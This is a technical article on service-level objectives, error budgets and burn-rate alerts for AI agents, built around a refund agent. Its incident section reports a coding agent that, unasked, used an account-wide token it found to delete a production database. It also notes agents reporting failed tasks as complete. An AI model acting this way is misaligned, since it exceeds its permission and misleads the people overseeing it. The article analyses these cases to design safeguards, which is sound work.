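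The ordinary copying trials also show why an indicator's definition has to specify whether recovery counts. The first attempt failed in 29 of the 56 trials, so the success rate is 48% when measured at the first deadline and 100% when measured by the final result. A customer who gets the right refund on the second attempt, 15 minutes late, is better off than one who never gets it, but the owners promised it within ten minutes.

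Confirmation was cheap, adding between 5% and 17% to the model charges for the two models whose bills could be compared, based on eight trials in each condition. Those figures exclude the cost of running the storage service. The checking program used about 0.2 seconds of processor time per task per minute.

When the researchers put the exact target, condition and deadline in the agent's instructions, failures fell from 23 of 56 to eight of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight failures as complete. An owner who has written a good condition should therefore show it to the agent and check independently that it was met.

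The numbers will probably differ elsewhere. The study covers a single storage service, two simple tasks and one kind of fault, applied only to copying. Operators wrote the contracts from templates, and the agents were fallible rather than deliberately deceptive. A program can also check both tasks completely, but it can check only part of a refund. The comparison between signals seems likely to hold for other slow or distributed systems, including payment systems, which are often both.

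### Several indicators instead of one score

Agents can fail in ways other than being incorrect, and a single combined quality score can hide a decline in one measure behind a gain in another. Suppose the share of refunds with the right amount falls from 95% to 88% while the share of polite replies rises from 90% to 97%. The average stays at 92.5%, so the dashboard shows no change even though the shop is losing money.

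Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, from September 2026, describes how one company avoids this. Its engineers pick the few behaviours that matter for an agent, such as whether answers rest on the supplied information, whether the agent did what the user asked, toxicity, response time and cost. They measure each separately and can give each its own error budget. Where a judge scores from one to five, they set a passing score, for example four, so that the indicator is again a share of good conversations. Grafana sells the monitoring software for this, and the article describes the practice without showing that it works.

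Grafana Labs also writes that these behaviours "fail independently", which is right in the sense that an agent can be accurate but slow, or helpful but occasionally toxic. The failures can still be statistically related. For example, an overloaded order system could make the refund agent both slow and wrong, shrinking two error budgets for one reason.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) instead counts invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns against a single error budget, which determines how much the agent may do without human review. A single number is convenient for that purpose, but it treats a month with 700 cost overruns and 20 wrong refunds the same as a month with 720 wrong refunds. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) weights failures and sets a separate budget for each use of a model, because the same model can be used for credit decisions and internal searches, which need very different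 limits. Weighting reduces the problem, but someone has to decide how many slow replies equal one wrong payment.

Researchers have proposed many more dimensions than a team could watch. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) extends ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, with characteristics such as energy use, how often an agent needs user input, and the conciseness and consistency of its output. It also defines a machine-readable language for writing objectives. Two of the language's features suit agents well. Every metric has an uncertainty value, and a drift metric subtracts the previous period's average from the current one, so an objective can limit how fast quality changes. Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge that some of their characteristics, including creativity, have no precise metric yet. Their worked example requires the average wait for the first word of a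 reply to stay below one second. The share of replies that begin within a second would be a better indicator, because an average can hide a few very long waits.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to propose twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well its success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

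Their measure of consistent results shows what a success rate leaves out. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Take two refund agents that are both right 95% of the time. One always fails on the same 5% of requests, perhaps those with a discount code, and gets a perfect score of 1. The other has a 5% chance of failing on any request and gets 0.81. The shop can send every request with a discount code to staff and have almost no wrong refunds left. It has no such remedy for the second agent. (An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it.)

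Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on general research tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time. In customer service, the most common rule violation for all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is a good reason to give the refund amount its own indicator. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers discarded 24 of the original 50 after others found errors in them. The researchers also relied on a language model to judge the violations.

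They average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent.

Most of these metrics belong in testing before a release, because checking whether the agent is consistent means repeating the same refund, which the shop can't do with real customers. For live service, Google recommends five or fewer types of indicator. Three could be enough for the refund agent: runs with the correct result, runs finished without help from staff, and runs that stay under a cost limit.

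## How much failure should be tolerated, and which failures not at all?

Once the refund agent's owners have defined a correct run, they have to decide how many incorrect runs to accept. Reliability engineers reject a target of zero for nearly every service. Their argument applies to most of the agent's mistakes, even though the agent handles money, but a few kinds of failure need separate treatment.

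### Why not 100%?

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's first SRE book, weighs the cost of making a service more reliable against the benefit. Each step towards perfect reliability can cost 100 times more than the one before, because the service needs spare machines and the engineers who add them aren't building anything else. The benefit shrinks with each step, because a person whose smartphone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a website works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Google measured typical error rates between 0.01% and 1% for internet providers, so users can't distinguish a service's rarer failures from those of their own connection.

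A team with a 100% target also couldn't risk changing anything. Google adds that such a team would have time only to react to failures. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) allows exceptions to the rule against 100% targets, such as antilock brakes and pacemakers.

The argument about cost also applies to agents, but the one about users not noticing mostly doesn't. An unreliable phone hides a failed page load because the user just reloads the page, but nothing similar hides a $400 refund on a $40 order. A target of 95% is also far below the level at which Google expects users to stop noticing. At 95%, one customer in 20 gets a wrong result, and many would notice an improvement to one in 100. The shop can therefore defend 95% only by showing that a higher target would cost more than it is worth.

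Google calculates the value of higher reliability for a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% saves 0.09% of requests, worth $900, so the team should make the improvement only if it costs less than $900. The example assumes that every request has the same value, which is a fair approximation for page loads but not for agents, because a single agent run can lose more money than a thousand runs earn.

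### Ways to choose a number

A team with no other information can base its first target on measured performance. In Google's worked example, a game's servers answered 97.123% of about 3.7 million requests successfully over four weeks, so the team rounds down to a target of 97%. Google's first book had advised against this method because it can commit a team to a needlessly strict target. For agents, the target is at least as likely to be too lenient. If an agent gets 80% of refunds right and its owners adopt 80% as the target, they have formally accepted bad service. Measured performance is still useful because the people responsible for a target have to agree that they can meet it.

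Another starting point is how often people get the same task wrong. The shop's owners could grade a few hundred refunds that staff decided before the agent arrived, by the same definition of success they use for the agent. If staff got 96% right, a 95% target allows slightly more errors than before, which the shop might accept in exchange for answers within ten minutes. The sample should be old decisions covering the full range of requests, because staff now get the difficult cases that the agent hands over. The owners should also consider how errors spread, since an employee who misreads the refund policy gets some of their own cases wrong, while the agent can repeat a misreading 20 times an hour, day and night.

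How much failure to tolerate also depends on what users expect. Google might promise 99.9% availability for a typical product in its office suite, because other companies' employees can't work without it. It gave YouTube a lower target in 2006, when adding features quickly was more important.

The most informative method is to compare the cost of failures with the cost of preventing them. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop an average of $25 in unrecovered money and staff time spent on corrections. Without safeguards, the agent gets 90% of its 14,400 monthly runs right. The owners consider three measures, each added to the previous ones.

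| Measure | Correct runs | Failures prevented a month | Value at $25 each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program compares each refund with the order | 90% to 93% | 432 | $10,800 | $1,500 |
| A more capable model | 93% to 95% | 288 | $7,200 | $4,000 |
| Staff review every refund | 95% to 97% | 288 | $7,200 | $12,000 |

The review is expensive because spending two minutes on each of 14,400 refunds takes 480 hours, which costs $12,000 at $25 an hour. The owners should therefore adopt the first two measures and set the target at 95%. If a wrong refund cost more than about $42, the review would save more than it costs, and the target should be 97%. A full calculation would also count the good runs that each measure delays.

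All of these figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to rare, large losses. If one of the month's 720 wrong refunds paid out $20,000, the average cost would rise by about $28, to $53, and reviewing everything would look worthwhile. Stopping the agent from paying more than $200 without approval would be much cheaper. Once the damage from any one run is limited, the average cost is a reasonable basis for a target.

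The owners can also set different targets for different requests. Google runs its Bigtable storage system as separate low-latency and high-throughput services. The high-throughput service can cost as little as 10–50% of the price of the low-latency one because its users tolerate more delay. Similarly, the shop could pay for staff review only on refunds above $100.

### Outages at the model provider

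The agent can't complete a run while its model is unavailable, so the provider's outages limit which targets are realistic. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% uptime for its Claude API over the 90 days to 10 June 2026 and 99.46% over the 90 days to 26 August. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, but warned that this was an aggregate and that individual customers' availability could differ.

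If the refund agent failed whenever its provider was down, it would fail 78 runs a month at 99.46% uptime and 120 at 99.17%, or 11% to 17% of its budget of 720 failures. A 99% target would allow only 144 failures, leaving 24 for all other causes in the worse period. A 99.5% target would allow 72, and the owners would have missed it in both periods even if the agent had made no mistakes.

Treynor and colleagues suggest that a service's owners might reserve half the budget for their own errors and split the rest among the systems the service can't work without, typically five to ten. Each system then gets a tenth of the budget or less, which is the basis for the rule of thumb that a critical dependency needs "one extra 9" of reliability. With five such systems, including the model provider and the payment system, the refund agent's owners would allocate 72 failures to each. Anthropic's 78 failures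 would slightly exceed that share. The provider counts only once, even though the agent calls the model at every step, because an outage can make a run fail only once.

Uptime doesn't translate exactly into failed runs. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic recorded a four-minute overload of two models, which an agent with a ten-minute deadline could get through by retrying. An incident on 16 November affected the API for 73 minutes, long enough for about 24 refund requests to arrive. The software could send those requests to staff, and they would count as good runs if someone was at work to receive them in time.

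A backup model from the same company may fail in the same outage. The Next Web (2026) reported that a July outage hit OpenAI's APIs, ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex at once, the company's fourth disruption in four days. A second provider is a better backup for availability, but its model may make different mistakes with refunds, so the owners have to test it beforehand.

### From runs to steps

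Targets for whole runs imply much stricter targets for individual steps. If a run has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps and a 95% target, *p* must be at least the twentieth root of 0.95, which is about 0.9974, so each step may fail at most about once in 390 attempts. With a step success rate of 99%, only 82% of runs would succeed.

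| Steps in a run | Step success needed for 95% of runs | Step success needed for 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.98% | 99.80% |
| 20 | 99.74% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.99% |

The steps needn't share the budget equally. Looking up an order is easier than deciding whether a complaint falls under the refund policy. If 18 simple steps each fail 0.05% of the time, the two hard ones can each fail about 2% of the time and the agent will still meet its target.

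Real failures are rarely independent. An outdated copy of the policy could spoil several steps of the same run, and since a run can fail only once, clustered failures ruin fewer runs than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, all 20 steps would fail in the same 5% of runs, and the run would be as reliable as each step, at 95%. Owners who don't know how their failures are related can divide the budget by the number of steps. If each of 20 steps fails at most 0.25% of the time, the run fails at most 5% of the time, whatever the correlation.

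Failures can also cluster in time. According to Google's *Availability Table*, a 95% target permits 1.5 days of complete outage a month. For the refund agent, that is 36 hours in which every run fails, or 720 failures. One failure an hour all month would use the same amount of the budget, but customers and staff would probably find the outage much worse, so the owners may want a separate limit on how long an outage can last.

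Individual steps can fail more often if the agent can recover from its errors. In the *Harness-Bench* comparison, agents recovered from 89.8% of tool errors. If the refund agent did as well at every step, about 2.5% of first attempts could go wrong and only 0.26% of steps would ultimately fail. This works only for errors that the agent can detect and undo, so it doesn't help when the agent has misread the policy and won't know to try again.

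### Published targets

Teams will find few published targets to copy. Kurson writes in *AI Agents Are Everywhere. Their Operational Reliability Isn’t* that no AI lab publishes a numeric service-level objective for its agents or commits to an error budget. The article appeared on the site of Nobl9, which sells software for managing such objectives and would benefit if labs or their customers adopted them.

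Anthropic and OpenAI both publish uptime, including for their coding agents, so Kurson's further claim that no lab offers customers a public reliability dashboard like those of cloud companies is wrong. Claude Code had 99.38% uptime in the 90 days to 26 August 2026, and Codex had 100% between December 2025 and March 2026. These figures are records of past performance rather than targets, and they measure whether the service was working, not whether the agent did the task correctly, so they don't contradict the claim about objectives. Companies may have agreed on targets in private contracts, but for now an agent's owners have to work out their own.

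### Failures with no budget

Some failures are too serious to share an error budget with a slightly wrong refund. Google gives the example of an application that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers fix the fault while the service keeps running. If a user sees someone else's private contacts, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down until engineers have found the cause. The refund agent's owners could likewise sort its failures by severity.

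| Class | Example | Tolerated | Response to a single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable | Wrong amount, within the $200 limit | 720 a month | Open a ticket to correct the refund |
| Serious | Refund goes to the wrong person | 5 of those 720 | Find the cause as well |
| No budget | Agent deletes order records or sends one customer's data to another | None | Page someone and stop the agent |

When the error budget is zero, the burn rate is undefined because it divides the actual failure rate by the tolerated one. More importantly, an alert about leaked data arrives after the leak. The owners still need that alert, but they also need something to prevent the leak.

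Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, the founder of site reliability engineering, write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) that error budgets suited simple web services, but that Google's products now face some losses that must never occur. They name privacy breaches, data loss and breaches of regulations, which they say have "error budgets of zero". Learning from past failures also works poorly for a team that has tried hard to have none.

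Google's answer comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Engineers look for hazard states, meaning conditions in which bad luck in the surroundings would lead to a loss. They list the commands that one part of the system can give another, and ask of each whether harm would follow if:

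- the command never came when the system needed it;
- it was wrong or inadequate;
- it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it stopped too soon or went on too long.

They then look for explanations for each dangerous case. The part giving the command may behave wrongly or receive wrong information, the command may get lost, or the part receiving it may malfunction.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with a Google outage from 2021. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its allowance. It received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and, working as designed, calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified no one that the change was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage. The system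 had been in a hazard state for weeks, and a better success rate for the quota program wouldn't have helped.

Google reports that analyses like this take weeks of an engineer's time and have uncovered hundreds of dangerous scenarios in its systems. It doesn't estimate how many losses the method has prevented, and it isn't a neutral judge of its own new approach. Google still lists error budgets among the techniques that keep failures rare, and it uses a related method, CAST, to investigate incidents after they happen.

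### How an agent deleted a production database

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* (2026), the agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, and was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing.

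PocketOS rented its servers from the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a database, but it decided this was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine and sent Railway one command. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, though Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, but the older interface the agent used carried it out immediately. The same command made the backups look unavailable.

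Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite, and the customer got all of its data back. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes PocketOS's founder as saying that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Others may not get their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which months of work were reportedly lost.

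Abdelwahab has an interest in blaming the agent, but the account shows that Railway's system made the loss much easier. In Leveson's terms, PocketOS was in a hazard state once someone saved that token where the agent could read it. A token with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would probably have prevented the loss, even if the agent had made the same bad decision.

A promise that something will never happen does not protect against it. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a customer's production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). The company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its tools for undoing changes. Nine months later, a different agent working through a different hosting company caused a similar deletion at PocketOS.

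PocketOS's founder called for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message or typing the name of the database. That would help, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command when asked. Railway instead extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the older interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. A delay doesn't depend on one person making the right choice in a hurry, but someone still has to learn of the pending deletion in time, which didn't happen in Google's 2021 outage.

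### Tolerable rates for rare harms

Google's case against 100% reliability is also an objection to an error budget of zero. The safeguards in any system can all fail at once, so no design makes a loss impossible. Taken literally, a zero budget would also justify any expense for even the smallest improvement.

Safety engineers set an explicit tolerable rate for each severity of harm. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for hazardous but less severe failures, and once in 100,000 hours for major ones. The regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

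The refund agent's owners could likewise write down that they will tolerate one leak of customer data in ten years. Refusing to name a rate because it sounds callous doesn't make leaks rarer, and naming one helps them decide which safeguards to buy. If a leak would cost $500,000, one in ten years costs an average of $50,000 a year, so it is worth paying $10,000 a year for a safeguard that halves the risk. The owners can still sensibly tell the system's designers never to allow a leak, as long as the designers don't take this to mean that the actual rate is zero.

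Ordinary monitoring can't confirm that the agent meets such a rate. If each run has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* runs without a leak give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n* (the rule of three).

A month of 14,400 runs without a leak shows only that the rate is below about one leak in 4,800 runs. At 175,200 runs a year, that could still mean 36 leaks. Showing that the rate is below one leak in ten years would take 30 years without a leak. The calculation also assumes that someone detects every leak and that the agent never changes. A new model may have a different rate, so the count would have to restart.

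Engineers can verify lower failure rates by testing each safeguard separately. Suppose that access permissions fail to block a deletion once in 1,000 attempts, and that the recovery process fails once in 1,000 deletions. If these failures are independent, one attempted deletion in a million causes permanent loss. Verifying that rate directly would take about 3 million attempts without a loss, but each safeguard needs only about 3,000 tests without a failure, which a team can run on copies of its data.

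Protection then depends on safeguards failing independently, and the PocketOS incident shows how easily they can fail together. The backups were meant to protect against losing the database, but the command that deleted the database also made them look unavailable. The disaster backups survived because Railway stored them elsewhere.

Hazard states are easier to monitor than losses. A program can list every credential the refund agent can reach and confirm each day that none can delete order records. Because the program examines every credential rather than a sample, this check doesn't require years of operation or a statistical estimate.

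## How is a burn-rate alert calculated?

The refund agent's budget of 720 failures a month isn't enough to decide when to wake someone, because forty wrong refunds could be nearly two days of ordinary mistakes or two hours in which every run failed. Reliability engineers use the burn rate to tell these cases apart.

Google developed the method for web services, where the arithmetic is easiest to follow. Suppose a web service receives 5,000 requests an hour, or 3.6 million in 30 days, and its target is for 99.9% to succeed. Its error budget for the 30 days is 0.1% of those requests, or 3,600 failures, an average of five an hour.

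### The formulas

The burn rate compares the current failure rate with the rate the target allows:

burn rate = failure rate ÷ (1 − target)

If 1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10, and the 30-day budget lasts three days. In a total outage the burn rate is 1,000, and the budget is gone in 43 minutes.

The share of the budget that a fault uses depends on its burn rate and on how long it lasts:

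budget spent = burn rate × window ÷ period

The period is 30 days, or 720 hours, so six hours at a burn rate of 10 use 10 × 6 ÷ 720 = 8.3% of the budget. Counting the failures gives the same answer, because 50 an hour for six hours is 300 of the permitted 3,600.

The remaining formula gives the time until an alert fires. An alert rule averages the failure rate over a window, such as the last hour, and fires when the average exceeds a chosen burn rate. The average rises gradually, because just after a fault begins most of the window still contains healthy traffic. Cisco's *Burn rate demystified* derives the delay for a service that had no failures before the fault and then fails at a constant rate. After a time *t*, the fault fills a fraction *t* ÷ window of the window, so the average is the current failure rate times that fraction. The alert fires when this average reaches the alert's burn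 rate times (1 − target), which gives:

time to fire = alert burn rate × window × (1 − target) ÷ current failure rate

With an alert burn rate of 10, a one-hour window and 2% of requests failing, the alert fires after 10 × 60 × 0.001 ÷ 0.02 = 30 minutes.

If the calculated time to fire is longer than the window, the alert never fires, because the average can't rise any further once the fault fills the window. A result longer than the window can also reveal an arithmetic mistake. An example in Google's *How to alert on SLOs* gives 67.2 hours for a one-hour window, an alert burn rate of 6.72 and a 1% failure rate. The post used 672 in place of 6.72, and the correct answer is about 40 minutes.

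### Google's six designs

Google judges six alert designs by their precision, recall, detection time and reset time. Detection time is how long a fault lasts before the alert goes out. Reset time is how long the alert keeps firing after the fault has ended. If the reset time is long, a new fault may begin while the old alert is still active, in which case nobody gets a new message.

The simplest rule fires whenever at least 0.1% of requests have failed over the last ten minutes. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds and catches everything that threatens the objective, but it also often fires when the objective isn't at risk, because ten minutes at the tolerated failure rate of 0.1% use only 0.02% of the month's error budget. A team could receive 144 alerts a day, one for every ten-minute window, ignore them all and still meet its objective.

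A longer window makes the alerts more meaningful. Thirty-six hours is 5% of 30 days, so a rule that averages over 36 hours fires only when failures have used about 5% of the budget. It still detects a total outage in 2 minutes and 10 seconds. But even if someone fixes the outage immediately, its failures stay in the average, so the alert keeps firing for most of the next 36 hours.

Many monitoring systems can instead require the error rate to stay above the threshold for a set duration before an alert fires. For example, the average over one minute might have to stay above 0.1% for an hour. This filters out short blips, and the alert clears soon after the errors stop. However, a total outage then takes an hour to detect, as long as a 0.2% failure rate does, and by then it has used 140% of the month's budget. Even a momentary recovery restarts the clock. In Google's example, a service with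 a ten-minute required duration fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. The alert never fires, although each outage uses almost 12% of the budget.

Google's next design raises the threshold and drops the waiting period. To fire when a fault uses 5% of the budget within one hour, the alert needs a burn rate of 0.05 × 720 ÷ 1 = 36, which means a failure rate of 3.6% over the last hour. It detects a total outage in 2 minutes and 10 seconds, the same time as the 36-hour window. The times match because the alert burn rate multiplied by the window equals the chosen share of the budget multiplied by the period, so two alerts set to the same share take the same time to fire, provided both can fire.

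So the shorter window doesn't slow the alert, and it cuts the reset time after a total outage to 58 minutes. But it can miss slower faults. A burn rate of 35, for example, never reaches the threshold, yet it uses up the entire budget in 20.5 hours.

### Several burn rates, with two windows each

Using several rules together can catch both fast and slow faults. Google suggests paging someone when a fault uses 2% of the budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. Rearranging the formula for budget spent gives the burn rate for each rule. The table also includes a rule that opens a ticket when a fault uses 10% in 24 hours.

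| Budget spent | Long window | Short window | Alert burn rate | Failure rate needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6 | 0.6% | Page |
| 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 0.10 × 720 ÷ 24 = 3 | 0.3% | Ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

At a burn rate of 14.4 the budget lasts 50 hours, and at 6 it lasts five days, so somebody should act at once. At 1 it lasts the full 30 days, so the repair can wait until the next working day. The three-day window also catches brief faults that add up. Six faults spread over three days might each use 1.9% of the budget, too little for a page, but together they use 11.4%, which is enough to open a ticket.

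With only the long windows, this design has the longest reset time so far, because the ticket alert's condition can stay true for up to three days after the fault ends. A severe fault also triggers several rules at once, so the monitoring system has to suppress duplicate alerts.

The short windows reduce the reset time. Each is one twelfth of the long window, and the alert fires only while the average exceeds the threshold in both. When a fault starts, the short window's average crosses the threshold first, so the long window still determines the detection time. After the fault ends, healthy requests soon fill the short window and lower its average, so the alert stops even though the long window still contains many failures.

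*SLO alerting for mortals* (2021) simulates the difference on a small service that receives ten requests every five minutes, with one request failing in each of two successive intervals. The alert stays active for 55 minutes with a one-hour window alone, but for only ten minutes with a five-minute window added. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, which describes how the music-streaming company uses this design, adds the benefit that an alert that has stopped can page someone again if the problem returns.

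With only the short window, a few failures could trigger an alert. The service with 5,000 requests an hour receives about 417 in five minutes, so seven failures would push the error rate above 1.44% while using only 0.2% of the error budget.

Making the short window one twelfth of the long one is a rule of thumb. *Burn Rate Alerts*, from the monitoring vendor Datadog, recommends lengthening the short window slightly if an alert keeps switching on and off, but warns that the alert will then take longer to stop after a fault ends.

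Google includes the 24-hour ticket in its example code but not in its table of recommended settings. SoundCloud uses it, and Grafana's *Configure burn-rate notifications* lists it among the rules the software generates. If traffic is steady, it never fires without the three-day ticket, because a fault that uses 10% of the budget in 24 hours has also used at least 10% in three days. Staff can still learn from it that the fault is using the budget fairly quickly.

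The 24-hour ticket matters more in tools that can't average over three days. Datadog limits the long window to 48 hours, and Google Cloud doesn't support burn-rate alerts over more than 24 hours. If the 24-hour ticket is the slowest rule, a steady burn rate of 2 would exhaust the budget without setting off any alert, so the team would have to watch the remaining budget another way.

### One incident through all the rules

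Suppose the service has no failures for three days, and then 2% of its requests fail for three hours. That is 100 failures an hour, and the burn rate is 2% ÷ 0.1% = 20.

| Time since the fault began | Failures | Budget spent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes | 72 | 2% | The one-hour rule sends a page |
| 1 hour 48 minutes | 180 | 5% | The six-hour rule sends a page, unless the system suppresses it as a duplicate |
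| 3 hours | 300 | 8.3% | The fault ends |
| 3 hours 1 minute | 300 | 8.3% | The one-hour rule stops firing |
| 3 hours 21 minutes | 300 | 8.3% | The six-hour rule stops firing |

Neither ticket opens, because each requires 360 failures, which would have taken 3 hours and 36 minutes. Real services usually have a few background failures, and these count too. If one request an hour (0.02%) had already been failing, the three-day ticket would have opened after about 2 hours and 55 minutes.

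At a burn rate of 20, the whole budget would last 36 hours, so a 43-minute delay still leaves the engineer more than 35 hours to fix the fault before the budget runs out. The same rule reacts much faster to a total outage, which SoundCloud calculates crosses the one-hour threshold after 52 seconds.

The next table gives the result for the same incident under each of Google's designs. The precision and recall ratings are Google's, except for the recall of the 36-hour window, which Google doesn't rate. Its recall is good because the alert catches any fault that uses more than 5% of the budget within the window.

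| Design | Precision | Recall | Detection time | Reset time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute window at the target rate | Low | Good | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 36-hour window at the target rate | Better | Good | 1 hour 48 minutes | 34 hours |
| Required duration of one hour | Can be good | Poor | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| One burn rate of 36 over one hour | Good | Low | Never fires | – |
| Several burn rates, long windows only | Good | Good | 43 minutes | 4 hours 12 minutes |
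| Several burn rates, two windows each | Good | Good | 43 minutes | 21 minutes |

The required duration does surprisingly well here because the fault is moderate and steady. It would do worse with a total outage or an intermittent fault. The last design isn't the best in every column, but it is the only one with no serious failing. Its drawback is the number of settings, since each of the four rules has two windows and a burn rate. Google therefore advises teams with many services to choose one set of values and use it for all of them.

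### How far to trust the numbers

The recommended settings come from experience. Google calls them "reasonable starting numbers" and says the right ones depend on the service and on how many pages its engineers already get. It doesn't derive the 2%, 5% and 10% from the harm done by a missed fault or a needless page, so the 14.4 is calculated exactly from a 2% that is itself a judgement. The settings suit busy services with strict targets better than services with low targets or little traffic.

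Datadog's recommendations show how much alert thresholds can vary. Its one-hour rule triggers an alert when 10% of the error budget is used within an hour for a seven-day objective, 2% for a 30-day objective and 1% for a 90-day objective. These shares correspond to burn rates of 16.8, 14.4 and 21.6, which don't follow any obvious pattern.

SoundCloud kept Google's burn rates and windows but required each rule's condition to hold for between two minutes and an hour before the alert fires, which Google advises against. When a service has just started to receive traffic, even its three-day average covers only a few minutes of requests, so a few early errors can set off every alert at once. A short wait prevents this. The wait uses little extra error budget in a slow fault but more in a total outage, where Cisco calculates that a two-minute delay raises the budget used before the page from 2%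 to 6.63%.

Published results are scarce. Alves (2022), in *Operation-Based SLOs*, describes the online retailer Zalando's new system of objectives and credits it with healthier on-call work. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Zalando — Operation Based SLOs* (2022), which summarises the post, the company's reliability department tried the system on itself for three months, with alerts that used several burn rates and two windows. Alerts fell from 2 to 0.14 a day, false alarms fell from 56% of alerts to zero, and the department missed no incident that affected users.

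The figures are encouraging, but the department also switched off more than 30 alerts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the burn-rate rules. A rate of 0.14 alerts a day is only about 13 in three months. Even if none of the 13 was false, the true share of false alarms could be as high as one in five.

The formulas assume that every hour brings the same number of requests. Stark (2022), in *Error budget is all you need part 1*, shows that when traffic varies, a fixed burn rate causes false alarms at night and missed incidents at peak hours. On the example service, 1.44% of an average hour's 5,000 requests is 72 failures, or 2% of the budget. In a busy hour with 20,000 requests, the same percentage is 288 failures, or 8% of the budget. In a quiet hour with 500 requests, eight failures exceed the 1.44% threshold but use only 0.2% of the budget. In a sequel, Stark applied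 the method to a real record of web traffic and found one unusual peak at which the alert would have fired only after failures had used about 27% of the budget.

Stark's remedy is to set the threshold as a number of failures instead of a percentage. The service would then page someone if there were more than 72 failures in the last hour and more than six in the last five minutes, whatever the traffic. This keeps the alert tied to the budget, but it can miss harm when traffic is low. If only 60 requests arrive in an hour and all of them fail, the alert doesn't fire.

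A burn-rate alert also does not depend on how much of the budget earlier faults have used. The same 2% fault sends a page after 43 minutes whether the team has 95% of its budget left or 5%. After the page, the team has more than a day before the budget runs out in the first case, but only about an hour in the second. Cisco suggests opening tickets for smaller faults when the budget is nearly gone, or when planned maintenance is about to use part of it.

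## Do the standard alert settings work for agents?

Under the standard settings, a burn rate of 14.4 over one hour or 6 over six hours triggers a page, and a burn rate of 3 over a day or 1 over three days opens a ticket. Vendors now offer similar settings for AI systems. OpenSearch's *SLOs*, the documentation for a monitoring tool, gives the example of a target that 99.9% of generative-AI calls succeed over 28 days. The settings suit that target because a call counts as good if it returns without an error, and most calls do. They cause problems for the refund agent, both because its target is 95% correct results and because it makes only 20 runs an hour.

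### The burn-rate ceiling

A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so a burn rate can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − target). At a 90% target the maximum is 10, so an alert set to page at 14.4 can never fire, as Google notes in its workbook. A total outage would use only 1.4% of the service's monthly error budget in an hour, and the alert requires 2%.

The table gives the failure rate that each standard rule needs.

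| Target | Highest possible burn rate | Page at 14.4 (1 hour) | Page at 6 (6 hours) | Ticket at 3 (24 hours) | Ticket at 1 (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | Impossible | Impossible | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 10 | Impossible | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 95% | 20 | 72% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 99% | 100 | 14.4% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.44% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

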